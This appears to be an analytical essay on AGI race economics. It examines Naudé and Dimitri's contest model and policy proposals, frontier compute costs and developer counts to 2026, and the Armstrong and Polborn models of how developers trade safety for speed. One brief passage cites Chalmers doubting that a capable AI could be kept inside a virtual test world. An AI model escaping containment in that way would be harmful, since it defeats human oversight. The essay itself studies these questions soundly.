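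If the leader seeks profit, the teams again drop out one at a time as the common unit cost rises. With the original rival, both teams are active while the unit cost is below about 3.06, only the leader is active between 3.06 and 4, and neither is active from 4 upwards. Difficulty now also affects whether teams take part. If the unit cost stays at 1, the rival leaves when b exceeds about 0.61 and the leader leaves at 0.8. The rival leaves at the same point when both teams seek profit.

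This version of the result depends on difficulty. If one team were certain to succeed, two profit-seeking teams would be in an ordinary Tullock contest, and no rise in their common unit cost would remove either of them. The claim that a difficult and expensive technology keeps the field small is therefore defensible only if teams seek profit and there is a real chance that they all fail. An entry cost also reduces the number of teams, as in the formula √(V/F), but Naudé and Dimitri's model doesn't include one.

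As evidence, Naudé and Dimitri estimated in 2018 that no more than about half a dozen teams could seriously compete for AGI, and pointed out that Amazon, IBM and Google dominated American patent applications in machine learning. They acknowledged that the patent figures left out Chinese firms such as Tencent and Alibaba. The estimate is now mainly of historical interest, and it was weak support for the model even then, because the model predicts only one active team unless the teams are exactly tied. A patent application in machine learning is also poor evidence that a firm is trying to build AGI. Naudé wrote, in an article republished by UNU-MERIT, a research institute of the United Nations University, that very few groups, "if any", seemed to be investing in a super-AI at the time, so the estimate covered teams that could compete rather than teams that were competing. Several developers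 now spend heavily on frontier AI, which is hard to reconcile with the first proposition but not with the second.

The model provides no basis for the other half of the argument, that fewer teams make AGI safer, because no team in it chooses how careful to be and no investment leads to a disaster. Naudé and Dimitri take that link from Armstrong and colleagues, in whose model teams have fixed abilities and choose only how much safety to give up. Combining the two models is not straightforward, because a team that spends more on research might also spend more on safety, or might cut safety to pay for the research. In the later model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, so the model determines both.

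### Four proposals for governments

Naudé and Dimitri reject a ban on AGI research as infeasible and instead propose a second prize, public procurement, a tax on the winner, and changes to patent law. The effect of each measure depends on how it changes the competition coefficient. Raising the highest coefficient leads to more investment and a higher chance of AGI, and changing which team has the highest coefficient changes who builds it.

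#### A second prize

A government could reward an advanced system that falls short of AGI. In the paper, this second prize is worth α, a fraction of the main prize (a different quantity from the α that measures how decisive a lead is). A team that reaches AGI gets only the main prize. The ceiling on its chance of reaching just the intermediate result is d, which is higher than a because the target is easier. The expected reward now depends on a + αd instead of a, and the coefficient becomes

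ρ′ = (a + αd)/c − b.

This is larger than ρ, so the active team invests more. Because a and d cannot add up to more than 1, this example uses lower numbers than before: a = 0.4, d = 0.5, b = 0.1 and c = 1. Without a second prize, the team invests 0.3 and has a 30 percent chance of building AGI. With a second prize worth 40 percent of the main one, it invests 0.5 and has about a 33 percent chance. The paper's printed formula for this chance, a + αd − bc, would give 50 percent, but the chance cannot exceed 40 percent here. The correct formula is a(1 − bc/(a + αd)).

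Naudé and Dimitri recognise that a second prize makes AGI more likely, and say that this makes public control more urgent. They also expect the extra investment to improve the quality of the AGI, but quality does not appear in any of their equations. They write in one place that a second prize brings in more competitors and in another that it may leave fewer able to afford the race. According to their algebra, when teams maximise their chance of winning, only one is active even with a second prize. When the leader seeks profit, a second prize can bring in another team. For example, if the unit cost is 3 and a rival with a = 0.3 is added to the example, the rival enters only if there is a second prize.

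The model also assumes that investment raises the chances of AGI and of the intermediate result in fixed proportion, so a team cannot aim for the second prize instead of AGI. This may make the proposal look worse than it is, because giving developers a safer target is probably the best reason to offer a second prize. Naudé suggests in the UNU-MERIT article that governments could buy "a less-than-best version of super-AI", and expects rival groups to cooperate more as a result. To test either idea, a model would have to let teams choose their target and decide whether to work together.

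#### Public procurement

Under public procurement, the government attaches conditions to what it buys. Naudé and Dimitri take their examples from the philosopher David Chalmers. Some conditions would apply to the system itself, for example by forbidding it to have goals of its own. Others would limit its contact with people, for example by requiring that it first be tested in a virtual world, although Chalmers doubted that a sufficiently capable system could be kept there.

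Meeting a contract's conditions costs money, and the model gives an idea of how much a government might have to pay as a result. If the conditions raise the leader's unit cost by half, from 1 to 1.5, the leader's coefficient drops from 0.6 to 0.33. That is below the rival's 0.5, so a rival that refuses the contract overtakes the leader. To keep the leader ahead, the government has to make winning worth about 31 percent more to the leader. For a prize of $900 billion, it would have to promise more than $280 billion if the leader succeeds. This payment would be smaller if the conditions cost less to meet or if the rival were further behind.

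The second argument for procurement is that it can coordinate the search for AGI and avoid excessive competition. Naudé and Dimitri want a coalition of governments, such as the European Union, to lead the work. They regard AGI as a public good that would benefit every country even if only one project produced it, and they accept that their proposal amounts to nationalisation. But under their first proposition only one team is active, so such a coalition would have little to coordinate. The argument is stronger when teams seek profit and several are spending at once.

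*‘Artificial general intelligence’, economic development and public policy*, a shorter article by Naudé and Dimitri, adds that procurement could help pay the high sunk costs of research on a friendly AGI. The model supports this if the government can tell which team is careful. A subsidy covering just over 12.5 percent of the rival's costs puts the rival ahead of the leader. Subsidizing every team raises every coefficient and only speeds up the race.

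The 2018 paper does not model procurement separately from the second prize. Naudé and Dimitri later argued, in *Public Procurement and Innovation for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, that developers have too little incentive to follow ethical guidelines for AI, and that government purchasing could provide that incentive. Naudé, Gries and Dimitri (2024) built a simple model of how it could do so in *Directing Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Diffusion*.

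#### A tax that falls with friendliness

The third proposal is a tax on whichever team builds AGI. The government gives the system a friendliness score f between 0 and 1 and sets the tax rate at t = 1 − f. A perfectly friendly system pays nothing, and a completely unfriendly one loses the whole prize, which in effect nationalises it. A team facing a tax rate t has the coefficient

δ = (1 − t)a/c − b.

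A tax of 50 percent has the same effect on research as doubling the unit cost. The leader in the main example cuts its investment from 0.6 to 0.2, and its chance of building AGI falls from 60 to 40 percent. If the tax is 75 percent or more, the leader invests nothing.

Naudé and Dimitri also claim that taxes and procurement would "raise the amount of R&D needed to compete". Their algebra gives the opposite result for the tax, because the active team invests less and a rival therefore needs less R&D to match it. The tax does raise the minimum level of technology at which entry is worthwhile, since a must exceed bc/(1 − t). At a tax rate of 50 percent, this minimum doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. The tax therefore keeps out teams with a poor chance of success.

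More promisingly, careful teams pay a lower tax rate than careless ones. If the leader's system scores 0.7 for friendliness and the rival's scores 1, the leader pays 30 percent and its coefficient falls to 0.36. The rival pays nothing, keeps its coefficient of 0.5, and replaces the leader. Naudé and Dimitri favour combining a high tax on unfriendly AGI with public procurement of a friendly one, which makes sense in their model because the tax lowers coefficients while procurement raises them.

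Naudé hopes that the threat of losing the system to the state would also discourage firms from cutting corners. The model cannot test this, because each team's friendliness is fixed. The government would also need a reliable score, and teams would have to trust it before they decided how much to invest. A tax on the winner would be useless after the kind of disaster it is meant to prevent, because there may be no survivors.

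The tax would have to apply in every country with a serious competitor. If only the leader's country imposed it, a rate above 12.5 percent would let the rival take over the race. In the UNU-MERIT article, Naudé accepts that the idea may need better global coordination, but suggests that a single country or region could in theory bear the cost.

#### Changes to patent law

The last proposal concerns patents on inventions made by AI. A company that built the first AGI could use it to make further inventions, and its lead would be worth far more if it could patent them all. Naudé and Dimitri expect such patents to increase the number of competing teams. Under their first proposition, however, a bigger prize makes the active team invest more but does not add a second one. If the prize is V instead of 1, the coefficient is aV/c − b, so doubling the prize has the same effect on research as halving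 the unit cost. When the leader seeks profit, a bigger prize can bring in a rival, which is closer to what Naudé and Dimitri expect.

Limiting these patents would work much like taxing every winner at the same rate, reducing investment without favouring the more careful team. A patent office could in principle favour that team by granting patents only for inventions from systems that meet a safety standard. Naudé and Dimitri do not propose this, and leave the design of the reform to future research.

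## What the frontier costs and how many developers pay for it

In 2018, Naudé and Dimitri had to guess how many teams could afford to compete for AGI, but much better figures are now available. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, published accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Anthropic filed a prospectus in October, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified about his company's computing budget. Epoch AI combines such disclosures with its own estimates of the cost of a final training run, a year's research, and matching a capability another developer has already reached.

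### What developers spend

Two other estimates by Epoch AI support its figure of 3.5-fold annual growth in the cost of a final training run at the frontier. The computation used to train a frontier language model has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 percent more performance each year. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives annual cost growth of about 3.4-fold. At 3.5-fold a year, the cost of a frontier run would rise from $100 million to about $4.3 billion in three years.

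Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on all its research computing in 2024, 9.6 percent of it on the final runs of released models. Over about a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing, 22.6 percent of it on final runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, 12.3 percent of it on final runs. For 2025, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's research computing at $4.1 billion. OpenAI expects to spend $121 billion on research computing in 2028, according to OODA Loop's *An Inside Look at OpenAI and Anthropic’s Finances Ahead of Their IPOs*.

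The figures that companies most often disclose cover all their computing, for both research and customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) cites press reports of what OpenAI and Anthropic paid for cloud computing in 2024 and 2025. For 2026, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion. Anthropic reportedly spent around $3 billion in the first quarter and was on course for $6 billion in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Its third-quarter spending came to nearly $10 billion. If the fourth quarter matches the third, its total for the year will be about $29 billion.

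| Developer | What the figure measures | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Final training runs | $0.5 billion | – | – |
| OpenAI | Research computing | $5 billion | about $8 billion | – |
| OpenAI | All computing | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | about $50 billion |
| Anthropic | Research computing | – | $4.1 billion | – |
| Anthropic | All computing | $2.5 billion | $6.8 billion | about $29 billion |

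OpenAI's research figure for 2025 assumes an even split between research and customers.

Both companies rent nearly all of this computing, so others pay to build the data centres. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. At that price, the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI used at the end of 2025 would cost about $72 billion to build. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects that the hyperscalers, companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google that run the largest data centres, will make about $770 billion in capital investments in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. Much of that spending is for ordinary cloud customers and advertising, so the total is a poor measure of what frontier AI costs.

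A developer that rents computing avoids the up-front bill but may still bear financial risk. Anthropic has promised to spend about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The company says short-term computing currently costs it significantly more than computing under multi-year deals. A developer can therefore stay free to leave the race by renting short-term, but it pays more for computing while it remains.

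### How good the estimates are

Denain and Wu estimate the cost of a training run from the number of calculations it took. They divide this by the number that one chip performs in an hour in practice, then multiply the resulting chip-hours by a rental price. For example, Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations. An H800 chip performs at most about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. If the chips ran at a quarter of that speed and rented for $2 an hour, training took 6.5 million chip-hours and cost $13 million.

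Neither the chips' speed nor their price is known precisely, so Denain and Wu assume that chips run at 15 to 35 percent of their maximum speed during the main part of training and cost $1.50 to $3 an hour. Within those ranges, the same run could have cost anything from $7 million to $33 million. Estimates are more uncertain for some models because their makers disclose little about how they trained them. Hailuo 02, MiniMax's video model, could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share for final runs from 22.6 to 12.2 percent, about the same as Z.ai's. Denain and Wu consider the lower figure an underestimate because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo.

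The estimates of total computing start from electricity. OpenAI disclosed how much power its data centres could draw at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the company's chips match the mix Nvidia was selling at the time, and converts the power into an equivalent number of Nvidia's H100 chips. That gives 1.74 million H100s for the end of 2025, close to the 1.64 million from a separate calculation based on OpenAI's cloud bills. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, giving 384,000 and 506,000 respectively.

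The figure for Anthropic is less reliable. It relies mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI, a rival and so not a neutral source, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. That is hard to square with Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025, which was only 42 percent of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests, plausibly, that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or used cheaper chips, since Amazon and Google supply it with chips of their own design. For Google and Meta, the main problem is working out how much of the parent company's large stock of chips its AI laboratory uses.

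### Catching up

The price of using a model of a given quality falls very quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of the decline that range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. These estimates cover the price of running a model, not the cost of training one, but that price affects what a newcomer could earn. A developer that reaches last year's frontier has to sell its model at this year's price for that quality. The leaders are also under pressure to lower prices, and according to Nolan, price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026.

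Training also gets cheaper for followers. Epoch AI's capability index combines the results of many tests into one score. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scores 142.0. Three months later, DeepSeek released a version of its R1 model that scores 142.2, and Epoch AI estimates that training it took about an eighth as much computation. xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, and DeepSeek-V3.2, from that December, score one point apart, and DeepSeek's model took less than a hundredth of the computation. However, Epoch AI labels its estimate for Grok 4 speculative, and both comparisons leave out the computation used for experiments.

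The followers' best models are mostly open-weight, meaning anyone can download the numbers that make up the trained model. They trailed the best closed models by an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Four months may be too low. The average gap in score was 8 points, the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones that developers cannot prepare for. It finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

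In October 2026, Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the frontier in cybersecurity by six to seven months. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that a British government institute had estimated the lag at four to seven months that summer. Models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*.

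Waiting accounts for only part of the saving. If frontier training costs grow 3.5-fold a year, the best model from four months ago cost about a third less to train than today's best, and the best model from seven months ago cost about half as much. To cut the cost eightfold in that time, a developer also needs better methods or help from the leader.

One form of help is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude models. The other evidence is weaker. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but a model could also learn to do this from AI-written text on the web.

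The split between final runs and other research gives a rough estimate of how much such copying saves. For every dollar spent on final runs, OpenAI spent about $10.40 on research computing in total, Z.ai $8.10 and MiniMax $4.40. If copying explains the whole difference, it saved Z.ai about 22 percent and MiniMax about 58 percent. MiniMax's saving drops to about 21 percent if its video models are excluded. A follower that could skip all exploration would save 90 percent, far more than the estimated saving for either company.

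Staying in the race is still expensive despite these savings. If a follower always pays an eighth of what the leader pays, its training costs still grow 3.5-fold a year.

### Three ways of counting developers

The number of developers at the frontier depends on the criterion used. One possible criterion is having at least a third as much computing power as the developer with the most. Five developers met it at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's central estimates.

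| Developer | Computing in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

SpaceXAI only just qualifies, and would drop out if OpenAI's true figure were near the top of its range. Microsoft or Amazon might also belong on the list, but little is known about how much computing power their own AI projects use. A newcomer would need about 580,000 H100 equivalents to qualify, which would cost about $10 billion a year to rent at $2 an hour each.

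Another requirement is a model near the top of the capability index. The leading score rises by about 14 points a year, so a model 5 points behind is roughly four months behind. By that standard, the number of leading developers barely changed between August 2025 and May 2026, though some of the developers were different. The last row of the table includes the developers in the row above it, and both numbers are minimums.

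| | August 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 150 (OpenAI) | 159 (OpenAI) |
| Within 5 points | At least 4: OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba | At least 4: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta |
| Within 10 points | At least 6: also Anthropic and DeepSeek | At least 7: also Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai |

The cut-offs are arbitrary, and the margin of error on a single score is often several points. Anthropic missed the upper group in August 2025 by a fraction of a point. By November 2026, its Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were the two models at the top of the index.

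The broadest count includes everyone trying to build AGI. Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, found 45 AGI projects in 2017, and an update he co-wrote found 72 in 2020. Most were small. Naudé and Dimitri's 2018 figure of half a dozen is closer to the five developers with frontier-scale computing than to either of these counts.

Many developers have entered or left the field since then. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot all started in 2023. That year Google merged its two main AI laboratories into Google DeepMind. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up that had been training large models, and Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.AI. All three start-ups then largely gave up competing at the frontier. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026, which gave xAI a much richer parent but left the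 number of developers unchanged.

Some of the remaining developers also have a stake in one another's success. Google and Nvidia are among seven partners that agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting shares in Anthropic when it went public, as Oreskovic (2026) reports in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. Anthropic also agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of its successor for up to $15 billion a year. In exchange for the rent, SpaceXAI gives up computing power it could have used to compete.

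### Who else has the computing power

The five developers in the table together used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. The world total in operation was probably between 12 and 16 million, depending on how long buyers take to install new chips. The five therefore used about 38 to 51 percent of that total. Epoch AI thinks the share was probably below half.

Companies that own these chips often rent them to others. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing, but its cloud business used about half of that. Amazon and Microsoft own many of the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent. Any of the three owners could use more computing for its own models by renting out less, so each faces a lower barrier than a start-up with the same ambitions. But it would lose rental income, which is currently very high.

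The rest of the world's computing has many uses, including smaller language models, image and video generation, and social media recommendation systems. Little of it is idle. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, and a newcomer would have to outbid the current users.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also taking a growing share of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI calculates that if they started with 20 percent and their stock quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80 percent within five. If that happened, a new developer could get frontier-scale computing only by taking it from the leaders or building it. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, and the computing needed to compete would grow several times over in that time.

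Chinese developers are further from having enough computing power. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, one of the largest in China, has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. Horinger's capacity is roughly 105,000 H100 equivalents, about as much as OpenAI used at the end of 2023.

### Revenue and valuations beside cost

Revenue has grown at least as fast as the cost of training frontier models. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose fiftyfold, from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $105 billion by August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Over the same period, the cost of a frontier training run would have risen about 27-fold if it grew 3.5-fold a year. The revenue total is slightly overstated, because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies, while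 OpenAI counts only its own share.

Hardly any of this revenue goes to smaller developers. You and Bye report that every other company dedicated to building models earned less than $1 billion a year in late 2025 or 2026. The six leading Chinese AI companies together make about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025, Anthropic spent 91 cents on research computing for each dollar of revenue. MiniMax spent about $2.70 in the first nine months of the year and Z.ai about $6.80 in the first six. Copying may have reduced MiniMax's and Z.ai's costs, but their sales were still much further from covering their research than Anthropic's were.

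The two leaders are also in different financial positions. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), while a quarter of its annual computing budget is about $12.5 billion. Its annualised revenue stayed at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Two months are too few to show a trend, but a lasting slowdown would matter because companies sign contracts for computing years ahead on the assumption that revenue will keep rising.

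Entry theory compares cost with the reward that developers expect, and current revenue is only a rough guide to that. You and Bye cite an estimate of about $175 billion a year for the revenue of the whole generative AI industry in June 2026. If that were the whole prize each year, the formula √(V/F) would give very different numbers of developers for different entry costs:

| Annual cost used as the entry cost | Developers the market could support |
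|---|---|
| $25 billion (half of OpenAI's computing budget for 2026) | 2 |
| $4.1 billion (Anthropic's research computing in 2025) | 6 |
| $141 million (MiniMax's research computing) | 35 |

The first row probably overstates the barrier, because OpenAI chooses to spend much of that money to stay ahead of its rivals, while the last row understates it for any developer that wants to lead. The actual number of developers near the frontier is close to the middle row's figure, though that may be a coincidence.

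Investors expect a much larger prize than this year's sales. Anthropic's share sale valued it at $1.5 trillion, and SpaceX's sale in June valued it at $1.77 trillion, including its rocket business. OpenAI has been raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Suppose the raffle model had five equal developers, each worth $1.5 trillion once it had paid to enter. The prize would have to be about $37.5 trillion, and a sixth developer would stay out only if entry cost more than about $1 trillion. Anthropic's commitments of $895.4 billion are close to that, but they also cover the cost of serving customers. If the true cost of entry is much lower, something else must be keeping the sixth developer out. It might lack chips or skilled researchers, or expect a much smaller chance of winning than the leaders have.

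A lack of financing has not stopped the leading developers so far. Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* traced nearly $50 billion of debt linked to the plan, much of which lenders had arranged before revenue surged in 2026. A developer can therefore borrow before it has the revenue if lenders believe the revenue will come, but they may not believe this of an unknown company.

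### The example of chip making

Chipmaking is the usual example of an industry in which rising costs left only a few companies at the frontier. Around 2001, a new plant cost roughly $2 billion, and about two dozen companies could make the most advanced logic chips, the kind that process data. Today a new plant costs about $20 billion, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still compete at the leading edge. GlobalFoundries, an American manufacturer, dropped out in 2018, when it stopped developing its next generation of chips because of the expense.

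Plant costs alone cannot explain such a steep fall. World chip sales roughly quadrupled over the same period. If the prize rose fourfold and the entry cost tenfold, the square-root formula would reduce 24 manufacturers to about 15. The cost of developing each new manufacturing process also rose, and companies that produced more chips could spread that cost over more units and learn faster from their mistakes. This looks more like Sutton's endogenous sunk costs than a fee that every entrant must pay.

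The cost of frontier AI training runs has risen by 250 percent a year, far faster than the cost of a chip plant, which rose tenfold over about 25 years, or roughly 10 percent a year. Yet the number of leading AI developers has not collapsed. The obvious difference from chipmaking is that AI revenue has kept pace with costs.

A chip factory is also much harder to copy than an AI model. A manufacturer needs special machines and years of practice to produce chips with few defects, and it can learn only a little about how to do this by studying a finished chip. AI developers learn far more from one another's models. As long as the leaders cannot prevent this kind of learning, more developers should stay close to the frontier in AI than in chip making.

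Many companies that left chip manufacturing still design chips. AMD gave up its factories in 2009 and now pays TSMC to make its products, and Nvidia never owned a factory. The high cost of factories reduced the number of manufacturers, but many designers remained. AI has a similar division between the owners of data centres and the developers that rent from them, which is one reason OpenAI and Anthropic could compete with Google. But while designing a chip is much cheaper than building a factory, renting enough computing for frontier research is still very expensive.

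### Separating cost from other causes

About half a dozen developers could compete at the frontier in 2018, and about as many can now, although the cost of a frontier training run has grown 3.5-fold a year, or about 1,800-fold in six years. This rules out the simplest version of the argument, that rising costs steadily reduce the number of developers. If the prize had stayed fixed and the entry cost had risen as fast as the cost of a training run, the number of entrants would have fallen by a factor of more than 40, according to the formula. The expected reward must therefore have risen a great deal, or the entry cost must have risen much less than the cost of a training run, and both are likely.

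It is much harder to tell how many developers there would be if the cost were lower, because cost and reward have risen together. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more computing, which produces better models. Developers also raise their budgets because their rivals do. With so few developers and only a few years of good data, there is no reliable way to separate these effects. Inflection, Adept and Character.AI withdrew as their costs rose rapidly in 2024, but each also had a very generous offer from a much larger company, so it is unclear how much cost contributed to their decisions.

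American export controls on advanced chips come closest to an experiment on the effect of cost, because they raise the cost of computing for Chinese developers but not for their American rivals. No Chinese developer is among the five with frontier-scale computing, which fits the prediction that a developer drops out when its costs rise relative to the others'. Still, at least three Chinese developers were within ten points of the top of the capability index in May 2026. Access to the leaders' ideas and outputs may have made up for some of the missing chips. China also differs from America in its investors, its customers and the state support for its companies, so the remaining gap cannot be attributed entirely to the controls.

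## Whether more developers make a race more dangerous

About half a dozen developers work at or near the frontier, and it is unclear whether the world would be safer with two or with ten. The answer depends largely on how much danger one careless developer adds, and whether that amount shrinks as the field grows. Armstrong and colleagues model it as shrinking, and find that extra teams usually make a disaster more likely. In Polborn's model the added danger does not shrink, and two developers are the worst number if they fear a catastrophe more than they want to win. Gan puts figures on the race, in months and probabilities, and his answer depends on how he counts the hazard.

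### When only the winner can cause a disaster

Armstrong and colleagues give each of n teams a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team then picks a safety level s between 0 and 1, and the team with the highest c − s builds the first AI. The AI works with probability equal to the winner's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

The maximum μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners on safety. At μ = 2, the most capable team possible leads the least capable by twice as much as any team could gain by giving up all safety. Enmity between teams is measured by e. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, so it does not care who wins when e = 0 and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

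Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If all the teams choose s, a team that cuts its own safety by a small amount ε (epsilon) raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, however many rivals it has. Winning instead of losing is worth es, so the cut brings in εes/μ. The cut hurts the team only if it wins, which happens one time in n, so the expected cost is ε/n. Gain and cost balance at

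s = μ/(en),

and the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). With five teams instead of two, a team gains as much as before by cutting corners, but its expected cost is 60 percent lower.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(e(n − 1) + 1), capped at 1 (full safety), so the weakest teams take the biggest risks.

If every team knows every capability, only the capability gap Δ between the top two matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to drop its own safety below s − Δ. Its payoff is then slightly less than s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader can choose that level of safety and still win. With a gap of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader accepts an 80 percent chance of disaster. Adding teams narrows the gap on average, and at μ = 2 it falls from 0.67 with two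 teams to 0.33 with five.

The paper plots the resulting risks without listing them. At μ = 2, its formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

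Extra teams raise the risk in every row, but enmity matters about as much. When everyone's capability is known, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 face nearly the same risk as two teams with an enmity of 1.

More teams make the race safer, contrary to the general rule, when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. The winner is then very likely to be a strong team that has no need to take risks. At e = 0.5, five teams become safer than two once μ exceeds about 3.8. The risk is by then only about 5 percent in either case, so this exception does little to change the general result.

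The table also contains the paper's best-known finding, that teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, attribute part of this finding to the original model's extreme assumption that the tiniest lead guarantees victory, which makes two teams cut safety drastically if they discover they are close. In their own model, luck also affects the outcome. Unless small leads are very decisive, two rivals are often safer if they know each other's capabilities, because those that turn out to be far apart compete less.

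### When the least careful developer sets the risk

In Polborn's model, each of N players chooses x, its lack of restrictions. A high x makes the technology stronger and helps the player win. But if any player's x reaches an unknown danger level, everyone suffers a catastrophe.

In this model, a player that is more careful than the least careful player lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. All players therefore end up with the same level of care, x, and the player that values winning most sets the upper limit on x.

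The payoffs are −1 for a catastrophe, 0 for losing and π for winning. A player with π = 1 is indifferent between losing safely and a gamble with equal chances of victory and catastrophe. At π = 0.1, it would refuse to gamble if the chance of catastrophe were above 9 percent, and at π = 10 it would accept a chance of up to 91 percent. Polborn concentrates on values of π up to 1, on the grounds that almost nobody would play Russian roulette for a prize, however large.

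The number of players enters through a comparison of gains and losses. Suppose all N players have the same x and one of them loosens its restrictions by 1 percent. Its chance of winning rises by α(N − 1)/N² percentage points, where α again measures how decisive a lead is. The gain is therefore proportional to α(N − 1)π/N². If the step triggers a catastrophe, the player loses 1 plus the π/N it could have expected to win. Dividing the gain by that loss gives

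α(N − 1)π/[N(N + π)].

This is the competitive pressure on each player. Players keep loosening their restrictions until loosening them by another 1 percent would cut the chance of survival by at least that many percent.

Polborn's example assumes that risk rises in a straight line with x. If P is the pressure, the probability of catastrophe in the safest equilibrium is then P/(1 + P). For α = 1, the results are:

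| Players | π = 0.1 | π = 1 | π = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 14.3% | 29.4% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 14.3% | 33.9% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 13.0% | 34.9% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 11.8% | 34.8% |
| 10 | 0.9% | 7.6% | 31.0% |

At π = 0.1, each extra player lowers the risk. A small step is less likely to decide the contest when there are many rivals, while the player's own loss from a catastrophe hardly changes. In Polborn's words, "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die." At π = 10, the expected winnings are a large part of what a player has to lose, and they shrink quickly as rivals join. The pressure therefore rises from two players to four, then falls, returning to its two-player level only at twelve. A third player adds to the pressure whenever π is above 1.

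A lone developer faces no competitive pressure, so in this model adding the first rival does more harm than adding any later one.

The reassuring column for π = 0.1 assumes that no newcomer has a higher π. The player with the highest π sets the risk, and Polborn keeps that value fixed as he adds players. If a third player with π = 1 joins two players with π = 0.1, the risk rises from 2.3 to 14.3 percent. Each new entrant makes it more likely that at least one player is reckless.

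The calculation is also incomplete when leads are very decisive, because the formula considers only small changes in a player's restrictions, and a large change can benefit a player when a small one does not. For π = 0.1 and α = 30, the formula gives a risk of 42 percent with two players and 32 percent with five. But at 32 percent, one of the five could loosen its restrictions by 5 percent and raise its chance of winning from 20 to 52 percent, while the risk would rise by less than 2 percentage points. The player would gain from this, so 32 percent is not an equilibrium. With larger changes included, the safest equilibrium for five players has a risk of about 38 percent. The risk in this example is still highest with two players, but by much less.

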